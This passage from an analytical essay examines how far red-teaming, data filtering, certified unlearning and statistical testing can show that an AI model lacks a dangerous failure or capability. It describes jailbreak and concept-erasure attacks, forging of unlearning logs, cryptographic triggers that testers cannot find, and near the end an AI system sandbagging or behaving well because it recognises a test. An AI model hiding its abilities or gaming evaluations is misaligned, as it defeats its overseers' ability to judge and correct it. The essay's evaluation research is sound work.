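| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 50% |

One good search can replace a great deal of sampling. If the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, an evaluator needs about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to get the same 3.17 bits of evidence. But a search counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses. For example, a red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the previous answers, has completed one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

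To estimate *q₁*, the evaluator needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the failure. Without one, a failed search may only mean that the search was weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that limits what an AI agent may do, with an attack adapted to it. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. An adaptive attacker could have used the standard attack instead, so 2.6% cannot be the most that such an attacker can achieve, and the paper acknowledges that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In one of the three applications, the attack success rate was 0% even without the defence, so a rate of 0% with Progent there provides no evidence about Progent.

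The other number, *q₀*, is easy to forget, but a search can appear to find a failure in a model that has none. Detectors raise false alarms, and a search can also put the failure into the model's output. For example, a search that adjusts an embedding to match pictures of churches might get a church out of a model that never learned what one looks like. Pham and colleagues checked for this by training two small models on handwritten digits, with one digit left out of the second model's training data. Their search worked significantly worse on the missing digit, which makes their 57.9% much more convincing as a sign of retained knowledge.

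The results for single objects also show why the control has to cover the detector. The search recovered no churches from a model treated with Forget-Me-Not, one of the seven erasure methods. This null result is informative because the classifier had recognised a church in 79.6% of the original model's attempts. But it had recognised a cassette player in only 6.4% of the original model's attempts at one, so it might have missed even a perfectly restored cassette player.

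### From 0% to 97.5%

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *VisualErase* how much the choice of search matters. They ran seven attacks on models from which various methods had erased nudity. One of the erasure methods, STEREO, trains the model against adversarial prompts to make the erasure robust. The table gives the share of cases in which NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, detected nudity.

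| Attack | What it varies | Original model | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompts) | – | 94.1% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| PEZ | words | 66.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| MMA | words | 70.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| RAB | words | 96.8% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| P4D | words | 100% | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| UDA | words | 100% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| CCE | a learned embedding | 32.4% | 76.8% | 16.9% |
| TINA+ | noise, without text | 100% | 92.4% | 97.5% |

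A developer could have reported a perfect result for STEREO by testing it only with PEZ, or almost complete failure by using TINA+. PEZ was a poor choice of test because it got less nudity out of the original model than ordinary prompts did. Which of the two erasure methods does better also depends on the attack, since AdvUnlearn does better than STEREO against P4D but far worse against CCE. NudeNet's false alarms inflate some of these figures, and when Xiang and colleagues rescore the images with another evaluator, the range for STEREO is narrower but still wide.

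Their test on Taylor Swift's face is an even stronger warning against relying on failed searches. Six attacks on the STEREO model recovered her face in 0% of cases, but TINA+ recovered it in 94%. If an evaluator had run only the first six and given each the 3.17 bits of the earlier example, the odds against the model still being able to draw her would have come to more than 500,000 to one. That calculation assumes the attacks were independent, but all six worked through prompts or embeddings, and the STEREO model had been trained to resist that kind of attack. The original model was also a misleading positive control. P4D and UDA recovered her face from it every time, but that is little evidence of their power against a model that still has the ability and blocks the usual routes to it. The control should be a model in which the failure is hidden in the way the evaluator fears.

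TINA+ searches for noise from which the model will produce a given kind of picture, so a sceptic could suspect that the face comes from the search rather than the model. But TINA+ recovered the face from the *VisualErase* model in only 6% of cases, which is some evidence against this.

For language models, the number of attempts matters as well as the method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One keeps rewriting the request, and the other wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack initially had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. The team then limited it to a single line of rewriting and gave the story attack five tries, so that each got at most five answers per request. Under those conditions, the story attack led by 66% to 16%.

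### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

One response to this dependence is to run searches that differ as much as possible. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used a set of such searches to test seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, generating over 100,000 images. They distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt now steers it toward something else. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes much less likely to draw the concept, and a prompt for it produces something similar instead.

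A prompt with the concept's name looks the same in both cases, because either kind of model draws something else. The suite therefore adds four kinds of probe to the usual attacks on text:

- Visual context: the erased model fills in the hidden part of a picture of the concept, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
- Extra noise: the evaluator adds random noise after each step, so that the model wanders further from its usual path.
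- Classifier guidance: a small classifier that recognises the concept in half-finished pictures steers the model toward it.
- Tracing: the evaluator watches what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

The results in the preprint, as the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, include these:

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Prompt attack | Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts still drawn |
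|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x look like avoidance. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, looks like destruction, and STEREO is somewhere in between. The learned embedding was the strongest probe overall, but it did not make the others redundant. In some cases, adding noise while using the original prompt and no optimisation brought back a church after both attacks on the text had failed.

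The last column matters when interpreting a failed search, because a model that could draw nothing would pass every probe. The two methods that resist the probes best also damage the model's ability to draw other things much more than the others do. This trade-off may not be inevitable. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) used two of the probes to test its own method, and reports recovery of 9.4% and 7.0% with 81.1% accuracy on unrelated concepts.

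Some of the probes have the problem with *q₀* described above. When the erased model fills in a hidden patch, the classifier sees the whole picture, most of which was already there. Its accuracy is 62% to 69% for all seven methods, including gradient ascent, and 78% for the original model, so it barely distinguishes a model that knows the concept from one that does not. A classifier used to steer the picture could also supply some of the concept. Running the probes on a model that never saw the concept, as Pham and colleagues did with digits, would show how much of the result comes from the probes rather than the model.

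### More attempts, more false alarms

The main objection to searching is that it looks for detector errors as hard as it looks for failures. Suppose that the model is safe and that the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts is

**1 − (1 − f)<sup>K</sup>**

With *f* = 1% and *K* = 100, this probability is 63%, so a detector that looks accurate on single responses would report a break in nearly two thirds of searches on a perfectly safe model. Nguyen and colleagues, who give this formula, add that a detector's accuracy on single responses is therefore not enough. Evaluators need to check the full procedure, including the selection of the best response from many.

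False alarms weaken a reported failure more than they weaken a clean result. Suppose this detector is added to a search that finds a real failure in 90% of unsafe models. The search then reports a failure in 96% of unsafe models and 63% of safe ones, so a reported failure raises the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 60%. A clean result still lowers it to 9%, but a safe model gets one only 37% of the time, which would give developers of safe models good reason to complain.

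Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that repeating requests can bring out many false failures along with many real ones. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. Keyword matching, a common scoring method, counts a failure whenever an answer contains no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the model failed on none of the requests when asked once and on all of them after 100 tries. A language model with stricter written criteria found failures on 50% of the requests after 100 tries, and an informal check by hand found them on about 42%. In another test, the team translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, while the stricter criteria gave it 2.7%. Of 50 selected answers from Vicuna, another model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

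The detector can also miss failures that the search produces. If its misses are random, more searching helps, because a detector that catches half of all failures has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing ten in a row. But if the failures fall in a blind spot, it misses all ten. The problem is worse when the search uses the detector's score to decide what to try next, because it will abandon a promising direction whenever the detector fails to react.

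False alarms can cause misses if the search stops at the first flag. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of a real failure, which the detector always catches, and a 1% chance of a false alarm. About two thirds of searches will then end on a false alarm. If a person later rejects that find and nobody resumes the search, the attack is recorded as unsuccessful, even though continuing it would have produced a real failure a little later.

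Red-teamers can deal with false alarms as vets do, by checking every find. In the example with *f* = 1% and 100 attempts, a search that runs to the end produces only one false flag on average. Xiang and colleagues checked the finds from three attacks on their own model, from which Taylor Swift had been erased. The celebrity detector had counted eight pictures as successes, but none of them showed a recognisable Taylor Swift. A fair comparison with rival methods would need the same check on their results. The search should also continue after a person rejects a find.

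Blind spots are harder to deal with, because people who check only the finds never see what the detector missed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one evaluator to guide the attack and a different one to make the final judgement, and acknowledge that they used the same model for both in two of their eight attacks. A second evaluator can only judge the outputs that the first one's search produced, so it is better to use several detectors during the search and treat a flag from any of them as a find. This adds false alarms. With three independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts rises to 95%, so human checks are indispensable.

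Using several detectors helps only if they miss different things. Saha and colleagues used four detectors to measure how often erased objects reappeared, and for each erasure method the four averages were within three percentage points of each other. This agreement is reassuring about random errors, but four detectors trained on similar web images could all miss the same kind of image. To find out, someone has to look at a sample of the outputs that none of them flagged.

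## Third view: build the system so that the failure cannot be there

Counting and searching both depend on the inputs the evaluator tries and on a detector that recognises the failure. Advocates of construction hope to avoid this dependence. A baker who never brings nuts into the bakery does not have to test every loaf for them. Similarly, a language model trained on no text about a subject should contain no information about it to output, whatever an attacker types.

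Such an argument would cover failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, and it would still hold when somebody invents a new attack. It also avoids having to remove something from a model that already has it. Rathi and Radford (2026) call this removal extremely hard in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and knowledge that unlearning seems to remove often returns after a little more training.

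Developers have three main ways to do this. They can filter the data before training, prove that a trained model is close to one that never saw the data, or surround the model with a procedure that provably blocks certain requests.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material about biological threats. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, or word pieces. The first 500 billion came from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science and worked instructions.

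Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with two or more of these terms go to the second stage, and the rest, over 90%, pass. In the second stage, a small classifier reads each document and lets it through if it looks harmless. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document the first stage flags, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later mixture. The "weak" filter does the same to the web documents but uses the classifier on the later mixture, where it removes only 4.96%. Even running both stages on all the data adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

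The team tested the models on the biology questions of the WMDP exam, which they had found easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The team dropped those 405. They also ran a version that shows the model the four options separately and counts the one it rates most probable as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

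| Model | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Options rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing when the options are rated separately, but they still beat guessing by nine or ten points on multiple choice. If we correct for guessing as before, the model with the strong filter holds about 14% of the answers, compared with 24% for the unfiltered one. Part of that 14% may come from eliminating wrong options.

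The results of further training are more impressive. The team trained the finished models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of paper that the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted tampering better than the team's two comparison safeguards in all tests but one. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the comparison safeguards, which scramble the model's processing of hazardous text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. General encyclopedia articles can disrupt a safeguard that blocks access to knowledge, but they teach little virology, so we should expect this result if the filtered models lack the knowledge.

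O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 steps is a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, because making the WMDP exam and its collections of papers cost over $200,000. They also acknowledge that other attacks might work better. A test of tamper resistance is a search for a successful attack, and failing to find one does not show that none exists.

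Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging for larger models. But the filtered models also got better at medical text as they grew, though more slowly, so a large enough one could still learn a good deal of medicine.

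A filter can also achieve much less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its margin over guessing, but it kept the other two thirds.

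Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a small model that another team had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly more resistant to further training than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was more susceptible to a few bad examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while toxicity or a willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering could support a claim that a model does not know how to culture a virus, but not a claim that it never insults anyone.

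### Proving that the data left no trace

Developers often learn only after training that some of the data is a problem. They can then retrain the model without it, which is called exact unlearning, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model. In certified unlearning, which takes less compute, the developer adjusts the existing model and proves that the result is statistically close to what retraining would have produced.

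Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Let *A* be the model that retraining would give and *M* the model that unlearning gives. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, state the condition as follows. For every set *T* of possible models,

**e<sup>−ε</sup>·(Pr[A in T] − δ) ≤ Pr[M in T] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>·Pr[A in T] + δ**

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, unlearning is as good as retraining. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and *T* contains all the models that can answer a certain hazardous question. If retraining would produce such a model 1% of the time, unlearning would produce one at most about 1.2% of the time.

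The condition holds for every *T*, so it covers every test that anyone could run on the model, including tests nobody has thought of yet. Neither counting nor searching can offer that. However, the proofs exist mainly for simple models. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), which introduced the idea, gives a method for linear models whose training loss is convex (the error forms a bowl with no dips above the bottom) and includes a penalty on large weights. A developer can calculate roughly how far the bottom moves when some data is removed, shift the model there, and add random noise to hide the remaining difference. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) mentions later guarantees for weakly convex losses. Large language models and image generators have far more complicated error surfaces, and Hsu and colleagues warn that the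 usual proofs assume a unique solution, which complex models may not have.

They also prove that two models can meet the condition and still disagree on slightly altered inputs. In their experiments with image classifiers, over 7% of the images that existing methods had supposedly removed left residual knowledge, meaning that the unlearned classifier recognised slightly altered copies of these images more readily than a retrained one did.

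Even a perfect certificate would not establish most absence claims in this field, because it covers particular data rather than an ability. An image generator retrained without 1,000 nude photographs can still draw nudes if its training data still includes a million others. To claim that the ability is gone, the developer has to identify all the data that could have taught it, as the data filter also has to do.

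### The same weights with or without the data

Certified unlearning compares a model with a hypothetical one trained without the deleted data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can verify unlearning by inspecting the weights, because training can produce the same weights with or without the data.

Their argument starts from how neural networks learn. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can give almost the same average, especially if they are large. If the changes from individual examples have variance σ², the chance that the average for a batch of *b* examples differs from the expected change by more than *r* is at most σ²/(*b·r*²), so doubling the batch size halves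 this limit.

Suppose someone asks a company to remove a photograph from its model. For each training step that used the photograph, the company finds another batch that lacks it but produces nearly the same change to the weights, and writes that batch into the training log instead. An auditor who replays the log will find that every step checks out, within the small tolerance needed for rounding differences between computers. This method, which Thudi and colleagues call forging, makes it look as if the company trained without the photograph, even though the model's weights have not changed.

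They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the image and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step usually differed from the real one by about a millionth. The difference stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew the batches from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of a procedure. The owner can claim to have run a particular algorithm, and an outsider has to be able to audit that claim. The same requirement applies to certified methods, because somebody must still check that the owner ran the certified algorithm.

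This conclusion partly supports the construction view, since it makes absence depend on how the model was made. But it also means that outsiders who have only the weights cannot verify a claim of absence. Forging does not hide an ability, though, because a model that answers hazardous questions has the ability even if its training log is clean.

In reply, *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn point has an extremely small chance of working as a forgery. But the proof excludes data engineered to work as a forgery, which is what a dishonest company would use. How much the result helps also depends on how exact a match the auditor can demand.

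Other researchers have tried to make the procedure auditable. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds countermeasures against two published ways of forging. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes comparisons with a retrained model as "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a statistical test of the model's outputs. This is easier to check, but it relies again on testing, which construction was supposed to make unnecessary.

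Outsiders often cannot examine the procedure used to build the largest commercial models. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training. OpenAI has stated that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for its open-weights model, but outsiders cannot learn the filter's miss rate from that statement.

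### A certificate for the filter's verdict

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and prove a property of a filter placed in front of it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for attacks that can make a model comply with a harmful request by adding a string of odd-looking tokens to it.

Their procedure, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20 erased tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

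Suppose that an attacker takes a harmful request *P* and adds 15 tokens. After 15 erasures, the filter sees exactly *P*. If it would have flagged *P* alone, the procedure must reject the attack, whatever the 15 tokens were. On any collection of harmful requests, therefore,

**share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of plain requests that the filter flags**

for every added string up to the limit. This is a real gain, because it replaces an endless search for attacks with an ordinary measurement of the filter's sensitivity on plain requests. The difference can be large. When Kumar and colleagues attacked a small classifier directly, 20 added tokens got every harmful request past it. With erase-and-check around it, the same classifier has a certified detection rate of 100%.

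That 100% comes from 120 test requests. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, even for requests of the same kind, and the classifier was trained on other requests from the same collection. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the certified rate was 92% on 520 requests. The filter missed the other 8% even though they had not been altered to evade it.

The certificate also covers only added tokens. An attacker who rewords the request, translates it or turns it into a story has written a new *P*, which the filter may not recognise. If the filter has a blind spot, so does the procedure, even though the proof is correct.

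Wider certificates take more computation. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination of erasures. With a limit of six tokens, this took 28 seconds per prompt. Each extra check can also raise a false alarm, although the small classifier still labeled over 99% of safe prompts as safe in that test.

### The detector inside the data filter

Saying that a filtered dataset contains no harmful documents is itself an absence claim. O'Brien and colleagues report that their list of terms caught 98.0% of the relevant documents in a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The figure was 98.2% when they added web documents, but they had taken those from documents the list had already caught, so it could hardly miss any. Both percentages work out to about 194 missed documents, which is consistent with the list missing none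 of the added web documents.

The list's sensitivity on web pages, which made up most of the training data, is therefore unknown. The list misses any page that explains a dangerous technique in plain language with fewer than two of the listed terms. If one in 1,000 of the 410 million web documents were hazardous, even a 2% miss rate would leave about 8,200 hazardous documents in the data.

Small leftovers can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. The best evidence that the leftovers in *Deep Ignorance* did little harm is the models' low exam scores, so the case for absence still relies partly on a detector applied to the finished model. Rathi and Radford offer a partial remedy. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text. The model loses some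 harmless knowledge, but with enough computing power the filter can still be highly effective.

The Anthropic experiment shows that a filter's good test result can mislead. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. On these, the best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. But when they added it as a second step in filtering the real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because the synthetic documents differed in distribution from real ones.

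LAION-5B is the best-known case of a filtered dataset that was less clean than expected. It contains more than 5.85 billion links to pictures, and developers have used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023), the non-profit behind it, wrote that it had developed its own "rigorous filters". In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and LAION withdrew it.

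Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a new version, "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). Child-protection organisations had supplied lists of links and hashes, which are short codes computed from image files. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online*, LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. That is about one link in 2.6 million, so an inspector who checked 3,000 random links would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding any of them.

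The word "known" matters here because a list can catch only pictures that someone has already found and reported. LAION's wording makes this limit clear, and other developers could follow its example. But people can easily drop the limit when they repeat the claim. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* first says that the new dataset reportedly contains no such links, and mentions only afterwards that the claim covers known ones.

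Cleaning the dataset also did not change models already trained on the old one. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed easily available until the week the cleaned dataset was released.

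### What the model can work out or look up

Even with a perfect filter, a model could infer information it never read or receive it from the user. O'Brien and colleagues tested the second possibility with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the filtered papers. Models trained on the filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with web search could find such passages by itself.

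Their reply is that someone who can give the model the right document, or a search tool that finds it, could also read the document without the model's help. This is a good reply for simple facts, but a weaker one for material that a layperson can find but not understand, where the model's explanation may be the main thing the user lacks. The experiment does not settle this, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. Adding one of the comparison safeguards made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given the abstracts.

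There is less evidence on whether a model can infer the knowledge that was filtered out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weaker than other open models of their size, so their failure to reconstruct the missing biology is weak evidence that a model able to reason through a research problem would also fail. Filtering can support the claim that a model has not memorised certain knowledge, but a developer who wants to claim that the model cannot help with a task has to test that separately.

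## Fourth view: testing cannot show that rare or hidden failures are absent

A developer who filters the training data still has to test whether the finished model can help with a dangerous task. Sceptics accept that such a test can find failures, but doubt that it can show the model is unable to help. If a failure is rare enough, or depends on a circumstance that the testers never reproduce, an unsafe model is almost as likely to pass as a safe one. A pass is then very weak evidence of safety, however carefully the evaluator corrected the count or ran the search.

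### How many clean tests a rare failure takes

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates where tests stop being informative. Suppose a model fails either at rate *p*, which would be unacceptable, or at a lower rate *rp*, which would be acceptable. As with a failed search, *n* independent tests without a failure multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio of the two probabilities of a clean run:

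**[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]<sup>n</sup>**

For small *p*, the logarithm of this factor is about −*np*(1 − *r*). An evaluator who wants the clean run to multiply the odds by τ or less therefore needs

**n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))**

With *r* = 0.5, so that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unacceptable one, the numbers are:

| Failure rate *p* of the unsafe model | Clean tests needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
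|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model would fail on 0.1% of prompts and the detector catches half of those failures, a clean run on all 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77. Someone who thought the model 50% likely to be unsafe should now think it 44% likely. With the same detector, even 100,000 clean tests halve the odds only if the failure rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

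All these figures assume a perfect detector, and a sensitivity of *s* again multiplies them by 1/*s*.

The same formula supports testing for common failures. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. If the evaluator only requires that such a model pass less than 5% of the time, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight test suites in the paper have at least that many. The paper therefore disagrees with critics who call safety benchmarks close to worthless. At a failure rate of 0.1%, however, meeting the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100.

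It also calculates that, at a 1% rate, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts.

Prompts written from the same template are clustered, and the usual correction divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation among them. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts count as about 274 independent prompts, which is fewer than 299.

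### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software decades ago. A common target for life-critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical testing could not show that failure rates were this low.

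They also rejected two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still took far too much testing. The other was to run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. Multiplying the programs' small failure probabilities gives the chance that they all fail together only if they fail independently, and nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without enormous testing. AI developers who stack safety filters face the same difficulty. Two filters that each miss one in 100 harmful requests will together miss one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same requests.

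Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an evaluator begins by considering every failure rate equally plausible, and the system then runs for a year without failing, the chance that it will run for another year without failing is only one half. The same is true for any other length of time.

AI companies can collect trials much faster than aircraft makers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day, and the company would have the three billion trials in little more than a day. But those trials would come after release, and an automated detector would have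 to judge nearly all of them.

### A context that testing rarely reaches

So far we have assumed that test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries were ordinary traffic, so the benchmarks may still resemble actual attacks. But if a model fails only on inputs that a benchmark almost never includes, a clean result puts no upper limit on how often the model fails in use.

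Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a minimum for the evaluator's error in this situation. Consider a self-driving car that fails only in snow. Snow makes up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of the driving in actual use. Let *L* be the difference between the average loss in snow and elsewhere, so that *L* = 1 if the car always fails in snow and never fails otherwise. A second car is safe everywhere. In use, their failure rates differ by at least δ*L*, but in *m* random tests there is a probability of (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> that it never snows, and then the two cars look exactly alike. The evaluator has to give both the same estimate, which cannot be close to the truth for both. For at least one of them, the expected error is at least

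**(δL/4)·(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>**

Suppose it snows in one test in 100,000 but on 10% of real trips, and the first car always fails in snow. After 10,000 random tests, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator has never seen snow, and the lower bound on the expected error is 2.3 percentage points. This bound is cautious because an evaluator who has seen no snow and guesses a failure rate of 5% is wrong by five points about either car.

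The bound applies to evaluators who draw their tests at random, but an evaluator who thinks of snow can choose to test in it. For evaluators who choose their own tests, Srivastava scatters the dangerous inputs at random among all possible inputs, so that each query hits one with probability ε, however the evaluator chooses it. But this also makes the dangerous inputs equally rare in use, on average, and the bound shrinks to (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about two in a million with the numbers above. The theorem therefore does not show that a skilled tester must miss a failure that affects 10% of real use. Srivastava restores the large gap only by assuming a cryptographic trigger that the tester cannot guess.

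Both bounds also assume that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one outside the dangerous context. Srivastava constructs such models as worst cases and does not suggest that they are typical. An extension to triggers with weaker effects seems to contain a mistake, because its formula for evaluators who choose their queries gives zero in the case that should reproduce the main result.

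Srivastava's solution is to use a probe, a classifier that detects from the model's internal activity whether the dangerous context is present. A sufficient number of samples is 18/(γ²*e*²) · ln(12/η), where *e* is the permitted error in the estimated risk, η the permitted chance of exceeding it, and γ the probe's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. With γ = 0.7, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about two million samples from actual use and as many from testing. But the probe is itself a fallible detector, and the evaluator has to know its error rates.

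### Capabilities that the testers did not draw out

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about capabilities instead of failure rates. A model's failure at a task shows that it could not do the task with the prompts, tools and training that the evaluators gave it. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether a better method would improve its performance, as one did with GPT-4 Turbo. Testing the components of a dangerous task separately doesn't solve this problem, because a model that barely fails at each one might learn what it lacks from examples in the prompt.

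They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, because evaluators then need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it can do. Evaluators can have an advantage over attackers if the company gives them a version without safety training, or lets them train the model on the dangerous task. The advantage disappears if the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them. A government with large resources and secret expertise may also be able to get the model to do things that evaluators can't.

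The exception does not apply to a system that pursues aims of its own. Such a system might use abilities that no tester discovered, or might deliberately do badly on a test, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Training the system on correct answers may reveal what it held back, but only on tasks for which people can supply the answers. Evaluators can also give the system a staged opportunity to misbehave. Misbehaviour would be informative, but the system could behave well because it recognised the test.

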